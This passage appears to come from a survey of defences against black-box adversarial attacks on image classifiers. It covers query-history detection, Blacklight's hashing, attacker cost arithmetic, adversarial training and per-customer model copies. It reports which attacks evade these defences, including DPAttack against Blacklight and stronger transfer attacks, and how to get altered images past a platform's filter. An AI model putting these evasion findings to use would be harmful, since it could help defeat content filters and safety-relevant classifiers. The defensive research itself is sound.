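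The defence lowered accuracy by 6.31 percentage points on ImageNet, compared with 1.16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.17 on handwritten digits. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so many ordinary photographs have two almost equally likely labels, and a detector that sees only three probabilities probably wrongly flags some of them as probes.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A query attack has to send many similar images, whatever the service returns. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this pattern:

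1. A neural network turns each query into a short list of numbers, its encoding. Similar pictures get similar encodings, even after a slight rotation or shift.
2. The service stores the encodings of each account's recent queries.
3. For each new query, it finds the k most similar encodings in that history and averages the distances to them.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, the service flags the query and can close the account.

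Storing encodings takes less space than storing pictures and reduces the privacy risk. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would trigger it if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would flag 1,000 of them, and Chen and colleagues concede that a real service may need a lower rate. Guo and colleagues object that nobody has shown that ordinary users don't send similar pictures. Someone who uploads several shots of the same scene might look like an attacker.

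*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the neural network with hashing. It computes one-way hashes from randomised samples of an image and keeps a small set of them as the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images share most of their hashes. Blacklight compares each new fingerprint with those from all accounts and flags the query if enough hashes match. It deletes the stored data periodically, for example every day or two.

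Blacklight detected most of the tested attacks after two to six queries. The Boundary Attack took longer to detect, just under 40 queries on average, because it starts from a different picture. For the other attacks, Blacklight flagged more than 90% of queries. Stateful detection flagged fewer than 2% in the same comparison, partly because it clears its history after every detection.

That difference matters if an attacker can open new accounts and continue where the last one stopped. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded against Blacklight, but 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against stateful detection. Later attacks, including DPAttack, have evaded this kind of detection. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight had a 0% detection rate against DPAttack.

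Where detection works, it can cost an attacker far more than the queries themselves. If an attack makes N queries at price q and loses D accounts that cost a each, the total is

C = N · q + D · a

At $2.40 per thousand, 180 queries cost 43 cents. If the service flags 90% of them and closes an account each time, the attacker needs 162 accounts, which at a dollar each adds $162. If it flags only one query in 50, the attacker loses about four accounts. Truncation can help by making targeted attacks need more queries. The 2018 attack that saw only the top score needed a median of 49,624 queries, which at a 90% detection rate would lose the attacker about 44,700 accounts.

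Chen and colleagues point out that this kind of detection cannot catch transfer attacks, which may send only one image. They suggest combining it with a model trained to resist transferred examples.

### Robust training

Adversarial training changes how the model responds to altered images, so it can work against every kind of attack. In the AAA experiments, an adversarially trained network kept 67.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,500 queries of Square Attack with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network kept 51.11%, compared with 9.25% for an ordinary network of the same design. In both cases, the attack failed on about 77% of the images that the trained network had originally classified correctly.

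On ordinary images, these networks' accuracy fell from 94.78% to 87.02% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. Training also took several times as much computation. The protection was weaker against changes unlike those used in training. When Square Attack used an l2 budget of 2.5 instead, the CIFAR-10 network was only 25.19% accurate.

A provider can defend specifically against transfer attacks by adding adversarial examples made on several other networks to the training data, which is called ensemble adversarial training. Li and colleagues considered such defences effective in 2020, but transfer attacks have become much stronger since. Still, in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the two best untargeted methods, OPS and DRA, raised an adversarially trained model's error rate only about 21 and 31 percentage points above the rate for the single gradient sign step. By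 this measure, robust training still greatly reduces untargeted transfer.

Some defences fail to make a model much more robust. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences on two data sets against attackers who adapted to them. On each data set, seven of the nine improved accuracy under attack by less than 25%.

### Different copies for different customers

If every customer uses the same model, an adversarial example that works on one customer's copy works on all of them. For example, someone could test altered road signs on their own car, then put up one that fools other cars with the same software. Zhang, Fang and colleagues studied how a seller could prevent this by varying the copies (*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, 2023).

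The simplest method is to retrain the model from a different random starting point for each customer. On a set of German traffic signs, only 6.5% of the adversarial examples that HopSkipJump found on one copy worked on another. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and training the copies jointly to differ more takes even more, because the computation grows with the square of the number of copies. Earlier experiments with joint training produced only two and six models.

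Zhang and colleagues instead modify a finished model without retraining it. One version adds the output of a second network, which creates steep bumps and holes in the scores, in different places for each customer's copy. An attack on one copy tends to run into the nearest hole, which other copies don't have. This reduced the share of adversarial examples that worked on another copy to 0.5%. If several customers combine their copies to search for adversarial examples, the protection weakens gradually as the group grows.

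The low rates are partly due to the choice of attack. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that works, so its examples lie just across the decision boundary, where even a slight difference between two copies can make them fail. An attacker could move the image further past the boundary, as the better transfer attacks do. They could also use a substitute model from elsewhere, which has none of the added holes. The modified copies all come from the same original and probably still share its weaknesses.

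Giving each customer a separate copy of the model also protects only other customers. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a platform's filter needs to fool only the model that checks their own uploads.
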